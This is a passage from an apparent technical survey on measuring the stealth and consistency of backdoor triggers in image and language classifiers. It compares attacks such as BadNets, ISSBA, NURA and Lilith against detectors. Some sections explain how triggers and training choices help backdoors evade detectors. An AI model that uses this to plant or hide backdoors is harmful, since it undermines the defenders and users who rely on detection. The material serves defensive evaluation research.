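This experiment shows that training on a fragment of the trigger is enough to plant the backdoor. It does not directly show that a fragment would activate the backdoor in a model trained on the full trigger, since the test pictures carried full triggers. An evaluator could check that by training on full triggers and testing on reduced ones, which would be the image version of the FTR. The 40% figure depends on a generous cut-off, which kept every pixel with a mask value above 0.05, so an even smaller fragment may be enough. But 40% of a CIFAR-10 picture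 is still about 410 pixels, far more than the nine in the corner patch.

Small masks can also help to find poisoned samples. Huang and colleagues ranked pictures by mask size and measured how often a random poisoned picture had a smaller mask than a random clean one. Chance would give 50%. Across 12 attacks and three datasets, the better version of their method averaged 96.5% on training data. It scored 91.1% on a smooth trigger designed to leave no high-frequency traces, compared with 51.3% for a frequency-based detector. Three kinds of attack designed to defeat the method escaped detection only partly, and doing so made them less successful or less stealthy.

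A small mask indicates a simple rule, which need not come from an attacker. Huang and colleagues applied the method to a gender classifier trained on photographs of celebrities, and found that the pictures with the smallest masks disproportionately showed blond hair and heavy make-up. These are ordinary biases in the dataset, but the classifier relied on them much as a backdoored model relies on a trigger. Removing every picture with a small mask would therefore remove some of these pictures too.

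## Measuring how consistent a trigger is across samples

A poisoned dataset can contain hundreds of triggered samples, and the trigger may look different in each one. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a trigger as the output of a function. The function can return the same trigger every time, draw one at random from a range, or compute a new one from each input. For example, a black square is a fixed trigger if it always appears in the same place and a varying one if its position is random.

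Two well-known attacks compute a separate trigger for each picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator network that takes a picture and produces a pattern to paste into it. They trained the generator and the classifier together, so the attacker must control the training as well as the data. ISSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* by Li, Li and colleagues (2020), only requires poisoning the data. It hides the same short string in every picture as faint noise that depends on the picture.

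A trigger can vary across samples and still be easy to see. *BackdoorBench* (2024) notes that Input-Aware triggers are often highly visible because the attack doesn't limit how much the trigger changes each sample.

Both attacks come with a formal definition, but neither definition measures how much the trigger varies. For ISSBA, Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if no two pictures receive the same trigger. This would be true even if the triggers differed by one brightness step in one pixel. Nguyen and Tran write $g(x)$ for the trigger of picture $x$ and require that, for every pair of pictures,

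$$\frac{\|g(x_i) - g(x_j)\|}{\|x_i - x_j\|} > \epsilon$$

for some positive number $\epsilon$. Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, tiny differences satisfy this definition too.

Consistency seems to have no established measure. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) lists it among the characteristics of a trigger, but as a category rather than a measure, and none of the metrics that Tajalli and colleagues compare covers it. Some researchers set their own rule. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), for example, requires each new trigger to have an LPIPS distance below 0.15 from the existing ones. The two measures below are not standard either, but they are simple, and an evaluator can compute them from residuals.

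### Comparing residuals

Suppose an evaluator has $n$ residuals $r_1, \dots, r_n$, one from each triggered picture. The mean pairwise cosine similarity is

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\|r_j\|}$$

The cosine of two residuals is 1 if they have the same pattern, even at different strengths, and 0 if they are orthogonal, as when they change entirely different pixels. The other measure is

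$$S = \frac{\|\bar{r}\|^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|r_i\|^2}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average residual. $S$ is the share of the residuals' total squared size that a single fixed pattern, their average, accounts for.

The table works out both measures for three residuals in a picture with only three pixels.

| Residuals | $C$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) in all three pictures | 1 | 0.64 / 0.64 = 1 |
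| (0.8, 0, 0), (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.213 / 0.64 = 1/3 |

The residuals in the lower row have nothing in common, yet $S$ is 1/3, because each residual makes up a third of the average. With 10 such residuals $S$ would be 0.1, and with 1,000 it would be 0.001. For residuals of equal size, the two measures are related by

$$S = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,C$$

An $S$ of 0.33 therefore means no consistency if it comes from three samples, but moderate consistency if it comes from 1,000. A report that uses $S$ should give the number of samples or convert $S$ to $(nS - 1)/(n - 1)$, which equals $C$ when the residuals are all the same size.

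$S$ has the advantage of accounting for the trigger's strength. If a white square brightens a dark corner by 0.9 in one picture and a light corner by 0.2 in another, $C$ is 1 but $S$ is only 0.71.

### When residuals give the wrong impression

Residuals can make a fixed trigger look inconsistent. The corner patch replaces the pixels under it, so the residual depends on the original image. Suppose the patch has five white pixels and four black ones. In a corner with a brightness of 0.1, the white pixels rise by 0.9 and the black ones fall by 0.1. In a corner with a brightness of 0.8, the white pixels rise by 0.2 and the black ones fall by 0.8. The cosine similarity of these two residuals is 0.36, although the patch is identical in both images.

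Blend has the same problem because it fades the original picture slightly as it adds the overlay. If the overlay and the two photographs are unrelated but have the same average brightness and contrast, the cosine similarity between the two residuals is about 0.5. When the evaluator knows the pasted pattern or the overlay, comparing it directly is better than comparing residuals.

Consistency is harder to measure when the trigger is a square placed at random. Two 3 × 3 squares placed at random in a 32 × 32 picture overlap in only 2.6% of cases, so if each square brightens its pixels evenly, $C$ is about 0.01. Completely unrelated patterns would score about the same, even though here the same square is visible in every picture. Shifting the residuals until they line up brings $C$ back to 1. An evaluator can report $C$ before and after alignment to show that the trigger varies in position but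 not in appearance.

### Different pixels, one feature

A classifier can also respond in the same way to triggers that share no pixels. Suppose one unit in a network sums the values of the three pixels in the worked example. Each of the three orthogonal residuals raises the unit's output by 0.8, so the triggers can't be told apart from that output alone. Real networks also combine many pixels into fewer features, and Abad and colleagues argue that a trigger unique in pixels may therefore not be unique in features.

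They estimated a "backdoor direction" by subtracting a model's average features on clean pictures from its average features on triggered ones. In a model with a BadNets backdoor, they then moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along this direction, without adding a trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

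Abad and colleagues also searched for new changes to pictures that would move the features in this direction. On one CIFAR-10 model with an Input-Aware backdoor, the search succeeded on 92% of pictures. This is weaker evidence that the different triggers share a feature, because they also searched directly for changes that produce the target class, and such searches can often fool a model that has no backdoor.

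To measure consistency inside the model, an evaluator can replace each residual with the change in the model's activations, $h(T(x_i)) - h(x_i)$, and compute $C$ and $S$ as before. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a related measure to compare two triggers in a language model. It averages the activation changes for each trigger and takes the cosine similarity between the two averages at every layer. For a single trigger that varies across samples, the individual changes are more useful because averaging removes the variation. Near the output, successful triggers will tend to produce similar changes because they all lead to the same class, so high similarity in earlier layers is better evidence of a shared feature.

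### Swapping triggers between inputs

The cross-trigger test checks more directly whether each trigger works only on the input it was made for. The evaluator puts one input's trigger on another input and checks whether the attack still works. Nguyen and Tran report how often the classifier still gave the correct label after the swap.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR with own trigger | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
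|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| German traffic signs | 99.3% | 99.8% | 96.8% |

These triggers are largely specific to their pictures, but only because the training included pictures with mismatched triggers and correct labels. When Nguyen and Tran left those pictures out on CIFAR-10, accuracy on pictures with swapped triggers fell to about 10%, the score of a classifier that labels every picture as the target class. Nearly any picture's trigger must therefore have worked on nearly any other. The training still penalised the generator for producing similar patterns, so varied patterns were not enough to make the backdoor specific to each input. A detector that looks for one pattern that works on every picture then easily flagged the model.

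How well ISSBA's triggers transferred between pictures depended on the dataset. On 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% with each picture's own trigger to 23.3% with another picture's. On photographs of celebrities, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that most faces have similar features, so the learned trigger generalises better. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned to recognise some trace of the hidden string, which is the same in every picture. ISSBA meets Li and colleagues' definition of sample-specific on both datasets, but on faces, a trigger made for one picture works on almost any other.

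After a swap, the ASR is easier to interpret than accuracy, because accuracy also falls if the swapped trigger merely damages the picture. For ISSBA, the ratio of the ASR with another input's trigger to the ASR with the input's own trigger is 0.23 on ImageNet and 0.98 on faces. A ratio near 1 means the backdoor is not specific to each input, no matter how different the triggers look.

The result also depends on how the evaluator moves the trigger between pictures. For ISSBA, the researchers added one picture's residual to another. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) reports the same kind of test for a different attack, whose success also fell sharply. Adding residuals is reasonable for faint noise but can give a false result for a pasted patch. A white patch raises the brightness of a corner from 0.8 to 1.0, a residual of only 0.2. Adding that residual to a corner with a brightness of 0.1 produces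 a dark grey square instead of a white one. If the attack then failed, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that a fixed patch was specific to each picture. The evaluator should therefore repeat the attack's own operation, such as pasting the same pattern or applying the same warp.

### Consistency in text

Text has no residuals, but the evaluator can compare the words that the attacker added or rewrote. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in two such passages, their overlap is

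$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For the fixed phrase "I watch this 3D movie", $J$ is 1 for every pair of texts. It is far lower for SynBkd, which rewrites each text to the same sentence structure. One rewritten review reads "When he got no movement, he had no idea." Another might read "When they left the cinema, everyone was smiling." They share only "when" out of 14 different words, so $J$ is 0.07, no higher than for many pairs of ordinary sentences.

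The evaluator can measure shared structure by running an automatic parser and counting how many of the triggered texts have the same sentence pattern. For a shared style, such as Biblical English, a style classifier can replace the parser. Both counts need a comparison with clean texts, since some ordinary reviews also begin with "when". SynBkd would then have low consistency in wording and high consistency in syntax, and a single score would not show both.

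*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts the sample-specific attack to text. In this attack, NURA, a language model writes a sentence to continue each text, and that sentence is the trigger. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on texts that carry another text's trigger. For comparison, it includes an attack with fixed rare words and a version of NURA trained without mismatched triggers.

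| Dataset | Fixed rare words | NURA without mismatched training | NURA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four topics) | 25.0% | 44.8% | 91.3% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 49.9% | 52.5% | 88.9% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 71.9% | 75.9% | 82.1% |

The fixed words work on any text, so their column shows the accuracy of a classifier that always picks the target class. On OLID this baseline is 71.9%, because the classes are uneven. The baseline makes the full attack's 82.1% weaker evidence of specificity than it appears on its own, although 82.1% is close to the model's clean accuracy of 83.5%.

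Without mismatched training, NURA's triggers also mostly worked on other texts, even though a language model wrote a separate trigger for each text. The classifier may have learned to recognise something the added sentences share, such as the language model's style.

### When the test trigger differs from the training trigger

Consistency within the training set does not show whether the attacker will use the same trigger later. Several attacks in the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, including Narcissus, use a stronger trigger at test time than in training. The table gives the PSNR of three such attacks on CIFAR-10, where a lower value means a larger change.

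| Attack | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 28.7 dB | 18.2 dB |
| Adap-Blend | 26.4 dB | 20.9 dB |
| Narcissus | 24.2 dB | 14.9 dB |

For Adap-Patch, the average squared error is about ten times as large at test time as in the training images. Measuring training images instead of test images can even reverse a comparison between attacks. By PSNR, Adap-Patch changes its training images less than the BadNets patch (25.8 dB) does, but it changes its test images far more. Adap-Blend appears to improve on ordinary Blend by more than 5 dB in the training images, but at test time the two are almost identical (20.9 and 21.0 dB).

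An evaluator can describe the gap by the cosine between the average training residual and the average test residual, and by the ratio of their sizes. If the attacker triples the strength of a fixed pattern, the cosine is 1 and the ratio is 3. A low cosine means that the pattern itself has changed.

An arbitrary change to a trigger can break it, but a deliberate search can find changes that keep it working. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks with a fixed training trigger were vulnerable when the test trigger differed from it in appearance or position. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a search for triggers in backdoored models that found patches that had very different textures from the original triggers and usually worked better. It concludes that training implants a range of triggers as well as the one the attacker chose.

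### Lilith

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed around this possibility. The attacker poisons the training data with a single trigger, called the anchor, and later uses other triggers that never appeared in training. The attacker doesn't know the victim's model and works with a substitute model and separate data. The attacker uses the substitute to choose an anchor that gathers triggered pictures into a tight cluster well inside the target class, then generates variants of the anchor and keeps those whose features stay close to that cluster.

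Feng and colleagues measure the success rate of the anchor, $\text{ASR}_A$, and the average success rate over the unseen variants, $\text{ASR}_F$. The trigger generalization gap is the loss between them:

$$\text{TGG} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR}_A - \text{ASR}_F)$$

They also report how much success varies between variants, because a high average could hide some that fail.

They tested all 75 combinations of five datasets, five model architectures and three poisoning rates. With 0.5% of the training set poisoned, the unseen variants succeeded at least 90% of the time in all 25 combinations of dataset and architecture. With 1% poisoned, the variants succeeded between 92.9% and 99.9% of the time. The largest gap between the anchor and the variants in any test was 5.4 percentage points.

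To find out why the variants worked, the researchers generated them in several ways for a CIFAR-10 model with 1% poisoning.

| Triggers at test time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The anchor itself | 99.5% |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variants, kept only if their features were close to the anchor's | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread variants | 91.4% |
| Random variants within the same limited range | 75.0% |
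| Variants outside that range | 10.1% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that success depends on keeping the features close to the anchor's. Selecting random variants by their features raised the success rate from 75.0% to 93.5%. But the evenly spread variants did almost as well, and the researchers attribute this to bounded sampling rather than to selection by features. So how the variants were spread within the range may also matter.

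The 10.1% for variants outside the range probably means the trigger had almost no effect. The study's formal definition of ASR excludes pictures from the target class, but if the tests included them, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 10%. The other rates would then be slightly too high, though correcting for this would lower 75.0% only to about 72%.

The study also proves a condition under which a variant must work. Let $\gamma$ be the target class's lead over the next-best class at the centre of the anchor's cluster. Let $\rho$ be the variant's reach, meaning the distance from that centre to the centre of the variant's own cluster plus the radius of the variant's cluster. Suppose that moving the features by a distance $d$ changes any class score by at most $Ld$. Within the reach, the target's score can then fall by at most $L\rho$ and a rival's can rise by at most $L\rho$,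 so the target class still wins if

$$2L\rho < \gamma$$

This condition doesn't require the variant to look like the anchor. Feng and colleagues don't estimate $L$, so the condition helps explain the results but can't be used to prove that a particular trigger will work.

Someone repeating the experiment should also apply the variants to a model trained on clean data. The attacker chose them because they moved a substitute model's features towards the target class, and some might do the same to a model with no backdoor. The variants are also not especially faint, since their average PSNR of 24.8 dB is slightly lower than what Tajalli and colleagues measured for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10.

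Lilith's trigger is completely consistent in the training set, because every poisoned sample carries the same anchor. A curator who recognised the anchor could search for it and remove every poisoned sample. But a run-time filter that blocked only the anchor would miss the triggers the attacker actually uses.

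## Testing whether stealth measures predict detection

Each detector relies on a particular signal, so a stealth measure can predict whether that detector will succeed only if the measure is related to that signal.

### The signals behind four defences

Neural Cleanse examines a finished model by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe it as the first detector of this type. For each class $y$, it uses a stock of clean pictures $x$ to search for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that together make the model give that class. A common way to write the search is

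$$\min_{m,t}\; \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot t),\, y\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model outputs $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalises large masks. Suppose that for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the mask must cover at least 60 pixels to make the model assign every picture to that class. If nine pixels are enough for "bird", then "bird" is an outlier and the detector flags the model.

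The search never uses the attacker's pictures, so the trigger's visibility has no direct effect. Consistency matters much more, because the search looks for one pattern that works on every picture. Complexity, meaning how much of the trigger the model needs, also matters. Xu and colleagues explain that such methods do well against fixed triggers such as BadNets and Blend but may miss WaNet, whose warp changes different pixels in each picture.

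STRIP, the run-time screen that blends incoming pictures with clean ones, measures how uncertain the model's answers are. If the model gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

This entropy describes the model's answers, not the trigger. If the model gives "bird" a 98% probability for a blend of a patched truck and a frog, with the other 2% spread evenly over nine classes, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. For the same blend without the patch, the model might give "truck" and "frog" 50% each, and the entropy would be 1 bit. STRIP flags a picture if the entropy stays low across many blends.

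STRIP can detect a trigger only if the trigger still works after the image is blended with another. A bright patch should survive blending more easily than a faint warp, so detection by STRIP should depend partly on visibility. A trigger that works only on the image it was made for may also fail after blending, in which case STRIP would miss it.

Spectral Signatures examines the training data. It runs all the samples with a given label through a trained model and collects their internal representations. It then finds the direction $v$ in which these representations vary the most and gives each sample the score

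$$s_i = \big((h(x_i) - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the sample's representation and $\bar{h}$ is the average for that label. The samples with the highest scores are the suspects. The signal depends on consistency inside the model: triggers that share no pixels can still expose the samples if they move the representations in the same direction.

Detection also depends on the poisoning rate. If a share $\epsilon$ of the samples with a given label are poisoned, and their average representation lies a distance $d$ from the clean average, the gap adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. In the patch example, 250 of the 5,250 pictures labelled "bird" are poisoned, so the gap has to be about 4.7 times the largest natural standard deviation to add more variance than occurs naturally in any direction. With the same trigger but only 25 poisoned pictures, the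 gap has to be about 14 times that standard deviation.

Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning (CLP) needs only the model's weights. For each channel $k$, it computes an upper bound $L_k$ on how strongly the channel can amplify a change in its input:

$$\|h_k(z) - h_k(z')\| \le L_k \|z - z'\|$$

CLP then removes the channels with unusually high bounds. It repairs the model without deciding whether a backdoor exists, so evaluators judge it by the attack success rate (ASR) that remains.

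CLP's signal may be stronger for less visible triggers. A faint trigger has to change the model's answer as completely as an obvious one, so the network may have to amplify it more. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why attacks with small pixel changes can be more conspicuous inside a model than BadNets or Blend. They tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that parameter-based defences could easily mitigate attacks designed to be stealthy in the image or the features.

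### Comparing 16 measures on ten attacks

Tajalli and colleagues tested whether different measures of stealth rank attacks in the same order. They ran ten attacks on four datasets, using two poisoning rates for nine of them. The tenth, DFBA, poisons no data, so it has only one configuration per dataset. This gives 9 × 4 × 2 + 4 = 76 configurations, all on ResNet18, an image network.

For each configuration, the researchers computed ten measures of the change to the image and three of separation in the feature space. One of the feature measures, the silhouette score, measures how much closer each sample is to its own group, clean or poisoned, than to the other. Another, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the distributions of the two groups are.

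The third feature measure, CDBI, is new. It compares the poisoned samples from each original class separately with the clean samples of the target class. This helps with WaNet, whose poisoned samples split into groups by original class. The silhouette score treats all of them as one scattered cluster, even if each group lies close to the target class.

There are also three parameter measures. UCLC is the highest of the amplification bounds that CLP uses. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is how much the trigger alters a channel's activity. TUP, which is also new, divides a channel's TAC in the backdoored model by its TAC in a clean model, then multiplies the result by the channel's amplification bound.

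The researchers oriented every measure so that a larger value meant a larger footprint, then computed rank correlations between pairs of measures. A correlation of +1 means two measures rank the attacks in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders. The table shows the average correlation for each kind of pair, first within each dataset and then with all datasets pooled.

| Pair of measures | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval (pooled) |
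|---|---|---|---|
| Input and input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature and feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Parameter and parameter | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input and feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input and parameter | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Feature and parameter | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

How much an attack changes the image therefore barely predicts how far its samples separate inside the model. The parameter measures correlate negatively with the image measures, but the interval for this correlation includes zero. The study provides stronger evidence that visibility doesn't predict an attack's effect inside the model than that less visible attacks have a larger effect there.

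The intervals are wide because the 76 configurations come from only ten attacks. Eight versions of BadNets share one trigger design, so Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks. On average, pairs of measures from the same space had a correlation 0.50 higher than pairs from different spaces, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

Part of this gap comes from measures that are calculated from one another, such as PSNR and mean squared error. Without PSNR, CDBI and TUP, the gap was 0.35, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.52. The two remaining parameter measures, UCLC and TAC, had a pooled correlation of only 0.05, so parameter measures are not interchangeable either.

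The strongest relation across spaces is between the l1 norm and TUP, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. Some of this relation may come from how TUP is defined. Suppose a trigger changes a channel's activity by 5 in a clean model and by 15 in a backdoored one, giving a ratio of 3. If a larger trigger added another 5 to both, the ratio would be 20 / 10 = 2, so TUP would fall even though the backdoor's contribution was still 10.

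### Where the ten attacks leave footprints

The next table shows each attack's average position on a scale from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest). Two of the attacks are new here. Grond is a clean-label attack that uses optimised noise and controls the training, and DFST applies a style filter to the whole picture.

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
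| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack has the smallest footprint in the image, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters, so no attack is best in all three spaces. The same three lead when failed and weak attacks are excluded, though Adap-Patch and Grond each have only one configuration with an ASR of at least 80%. Tajalli and colleagues retrained those two configurations until they had 15 runs of each. In every run, Grond had a lower UCLC than all 28 comparison models, and Adap-Patch had a lower silhouette score.

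Grond's result is less surprising than it looks, because the attack was designed to leave little trace in the parameters. Xu and Picek helped design it and later co-wrote the measurement study, so the measurements confirm that the design works but are not an independent test of it.

The researchers also tested two other architectures on CIFAR-10. The attacks ranked by feature footprint in a similar order on ResNet18 and VGG16, another convolutional network (rank correlation 0.85). The order was much less similar on ViT-Small, a transformer, where WaNet and BppAttack mostly failed. UCLC and TAC are defined for the channels of convolutional networks, so there are no parameter results for the transformer.

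### The check against ten defences

Tajalli and colleagues ran the attacks against ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, because agreement between measures doesn't show that any of them predicts detection. Three of the defences, including Neural Cleanse, reconstruct triggers. Four, including STRIP and Spectral Signatures, detect poisoned samples or triggered inputs. The other three, including CLP, try to repair the model.

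For repair methods, the outcome was the ASR after the defence, which is misleading unless it is corrected for the ASR before the defence. Suppose a defence lowers one attack's ASR from 100% to 40% and leaves another's unchanged at 30%. The second attack has the lower final ASR, although the defence had no effect on it. Differences between datasets can distort the comparison in a similar way.

To address both problems, the researchers used regression to predict each measure, and each defence's outcome, from the dataset and the original ASR. They then computed rank correlations between the residuals for the measures and those for the outcomes. A positive correlation meant that attacks with a smaller footprint were better at evading that defence.

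Image measures were most closely associated with the outcomes of defences that reconstruct a trigger in the image, feature measures with those of detectors that use the features, and parameter measures with those of pruning and repair. No measure predicted the outcomes of all ten defences.

This pattern follows from how the defences work. STRIP uses only the model's outputs, so concentrating the backdoor in a few channels affects STRIP only if it changes those outputs. CLP chooses which channels to prune using the same bound that UCLC reports, so the association between them is partly by design. The association confirms that this concentration is useful to a defender, but it is weak evidence that UCLC would predict the success of a defence that works differently.

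The sample is also small. The two datasets contain at most 38 configurations of ten attacks. Pairing 16 measures with ten defences gives 160 possible correlations, and about eight of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance if no measure predicted detection. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the correlation between any one measure and one defence.

### When the visible patch scores as the stealthiest

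BadNets has one of the larger feature footprints in the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* that it is generally among the stealthiest attacks inside the model. The two results are compatible because the studies measure different things.

The information-bottleneck study uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

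$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)p(b)}$$

Liu and colleagues estimate how much information the network's last hidden layer carries about the input picture and about the network's prediction. In an ordinary network, nearly every picture has a slightly different representation, so the first quantity would always equal its maximum. They add random noise inside the network during training to make the measurement informative.

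At several points during training, they compare the target class with the average of the other classes. They do this for the target class's clean samples, its poisoned samples and all its samples together. If $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in normalised information, $\mathcal{E}$ the set of training points and $\mathcal{K}$ the three groups of samples, the stealth score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{2|\mathcal{E}||\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}}\left(\Delta_{\text{input}}^{(e,k)} + \Delta_{\text{prediction}}^{(e,k)}\right)$$

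A lower score means the target class carries a more normal amount of information. The table shows the scores for four attacks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The percentages are shares of the whole training set and don't apply to the clean-label attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | SVHN, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.282 | 0.480 | 0.532 |
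| WaNet | 0.400 | 0.537 | 0.583 |
| Blend | 0.444 | 0.540 | 0.615 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 0.528 | 0.465 | 0.493 |

BadNets has the best score in one of the three settings and is second to the clean-label attack in the other two. Liu and colleagues caution that the clean-label attack used different poisoning rates. In the middle column, however, it poisoned 10% of one class, or 500 images, the same number as 1% of the whole set. The poisoning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the clean-label attack's lead there, though the gap of 0.015 could easily be chance variation in training.

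The contrast with visibility is clearer for FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Its PSNR was above 40 dB, but its score of 0.550 was the worst of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning.

The score depends only on how much information the representations carry, so two groups of samples with equal amounts can still form separate clusters. Liu and colleagues' plots show that BadNets samples form a distinct cluster early in training and stay apart from the clean ones. A detector that looks for clusters might therefore find them easily, despite the good score. The study compares its score with PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS but not with the results of any detector, so it does not test whether a low score helps an attack escape detection.

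### The same trigger with different training

Detection depends partly on how the model is trained, so even a perfect description of the trigger could not fully predict it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) kept the triggers the same and varied how intensively they trained a language model on the poisoned data.

They first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. Half of the models had a backdoor. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, reconstruct triggers. For text, this means searching for a string $t$ that gives a low value of

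$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x \oplus t),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)\right]$$

where $M$ is the model and $x \oplus t$ is a clean text with the string attached. Words cannot change gradually, so the search works on the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. The other detector is a meta classifier, which learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by statistics of their weights.

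| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a widely used language model, using SST-2 and the hate-speech dataset HSOL. They tested three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure) at three levels of training intensity. "Moderate" training used common settings. "Conservative" training used fewer poisoned samples and smaller updates, and stopped once the attack worked well enough. "Aggressive" training used larger updates and ran for much longer.

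In 12 of the 18 combinations of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, conservative and aggressive training both produced backdoors that were harder to detect than those from moderate training. On HSOL, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. The backdoors still worked, with an average attack success rate of at least 74% in every setting and often 100% after aggressive training.

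Training intensity affects the detectors in different ways. Aggressive training leaves the trigger unchanged but makes the model respond to the exact trigger and not to similar strings, so a search for the trigger gets little signal when it is close. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble the meta classifier's training examples.

Conservative training still leaves information that helps the search for a trigger, but even the true trigger's loss may be too high to count as a detection. In one case, Yan and colleagues found a loss of about 5.0 at the true trigger after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. The 5.0 figure seems too high for an attack that succeeded on most inputs in a two-class task, where the loss on each success is below 0.7, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

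The study covers only one language model and two datasets. Its attacker also controls the training, which someone who only adds samples to a public dataset does not. But developers who train on that dataset will choose different settings for their own reasons, so the same poisoned data could produce one model that a detector flags and another that it misses, even though every measure of the trigger's visibility, complexity and consistency is identical.

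### Designing the test

To test whether a stealth measure predicts detection, an evaluator should first fix the detector's false-positive rate. A detector that catches 90% of an attack's samples while flagging 10% of clean ones may be no better than one that catches 70% while flagging 1%. To fix the rate at 1%, the evaluator scores a set of clean samples and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The evaluator also needs a second set of clean samples to check that the rate holds on new data.

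*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows this procedure with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, using 50 clean prompts to set the threshold and 50 others to test it. The design is sound, but the samples are small. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise no false alarms on 50 prompts about 8% of the time, so observing none would not show that the true rate is much lower.

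This step is still needed alongside a summary over all thresholds. The usual summary, AUROC, is the chance that a random triggered sample scores higher than a random clean one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a detector with an AUROC above 99% on language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when triggered. If the scores of clean and triggered samples follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 99% catches about 83% of triggered samples at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 58% at 0.1%.

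The test also needs clean models, trained with the same data sources and settings as the backdoored ones. Without them, a detector could appear successful because it responds to something all the models share. In their main experiments, Yan and colleagues report detection rates only for backdoored models, so those results don't show how often the detectors flag clean models.

The evaluator should train each attack several times with different random seeds, because a single run could rank two attacks in the wrong order by UCLC even if the measurement were exact. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. UCLC and TAC typically varied by about 17%, while most of the feature measures varied by only a few percent.

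Finally, the evaluator can compare each attack's stealth score with its detection rate at the fixed false-positive rate, after correcting for ASR. Running more seeds makes each attack's result more precise, but the sample size is still the number of attacks. With ten attacks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. A stronger test is to use the measure to predict the detection rate of an attack that wasn't used to choose the measure.

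### How many alarms are real

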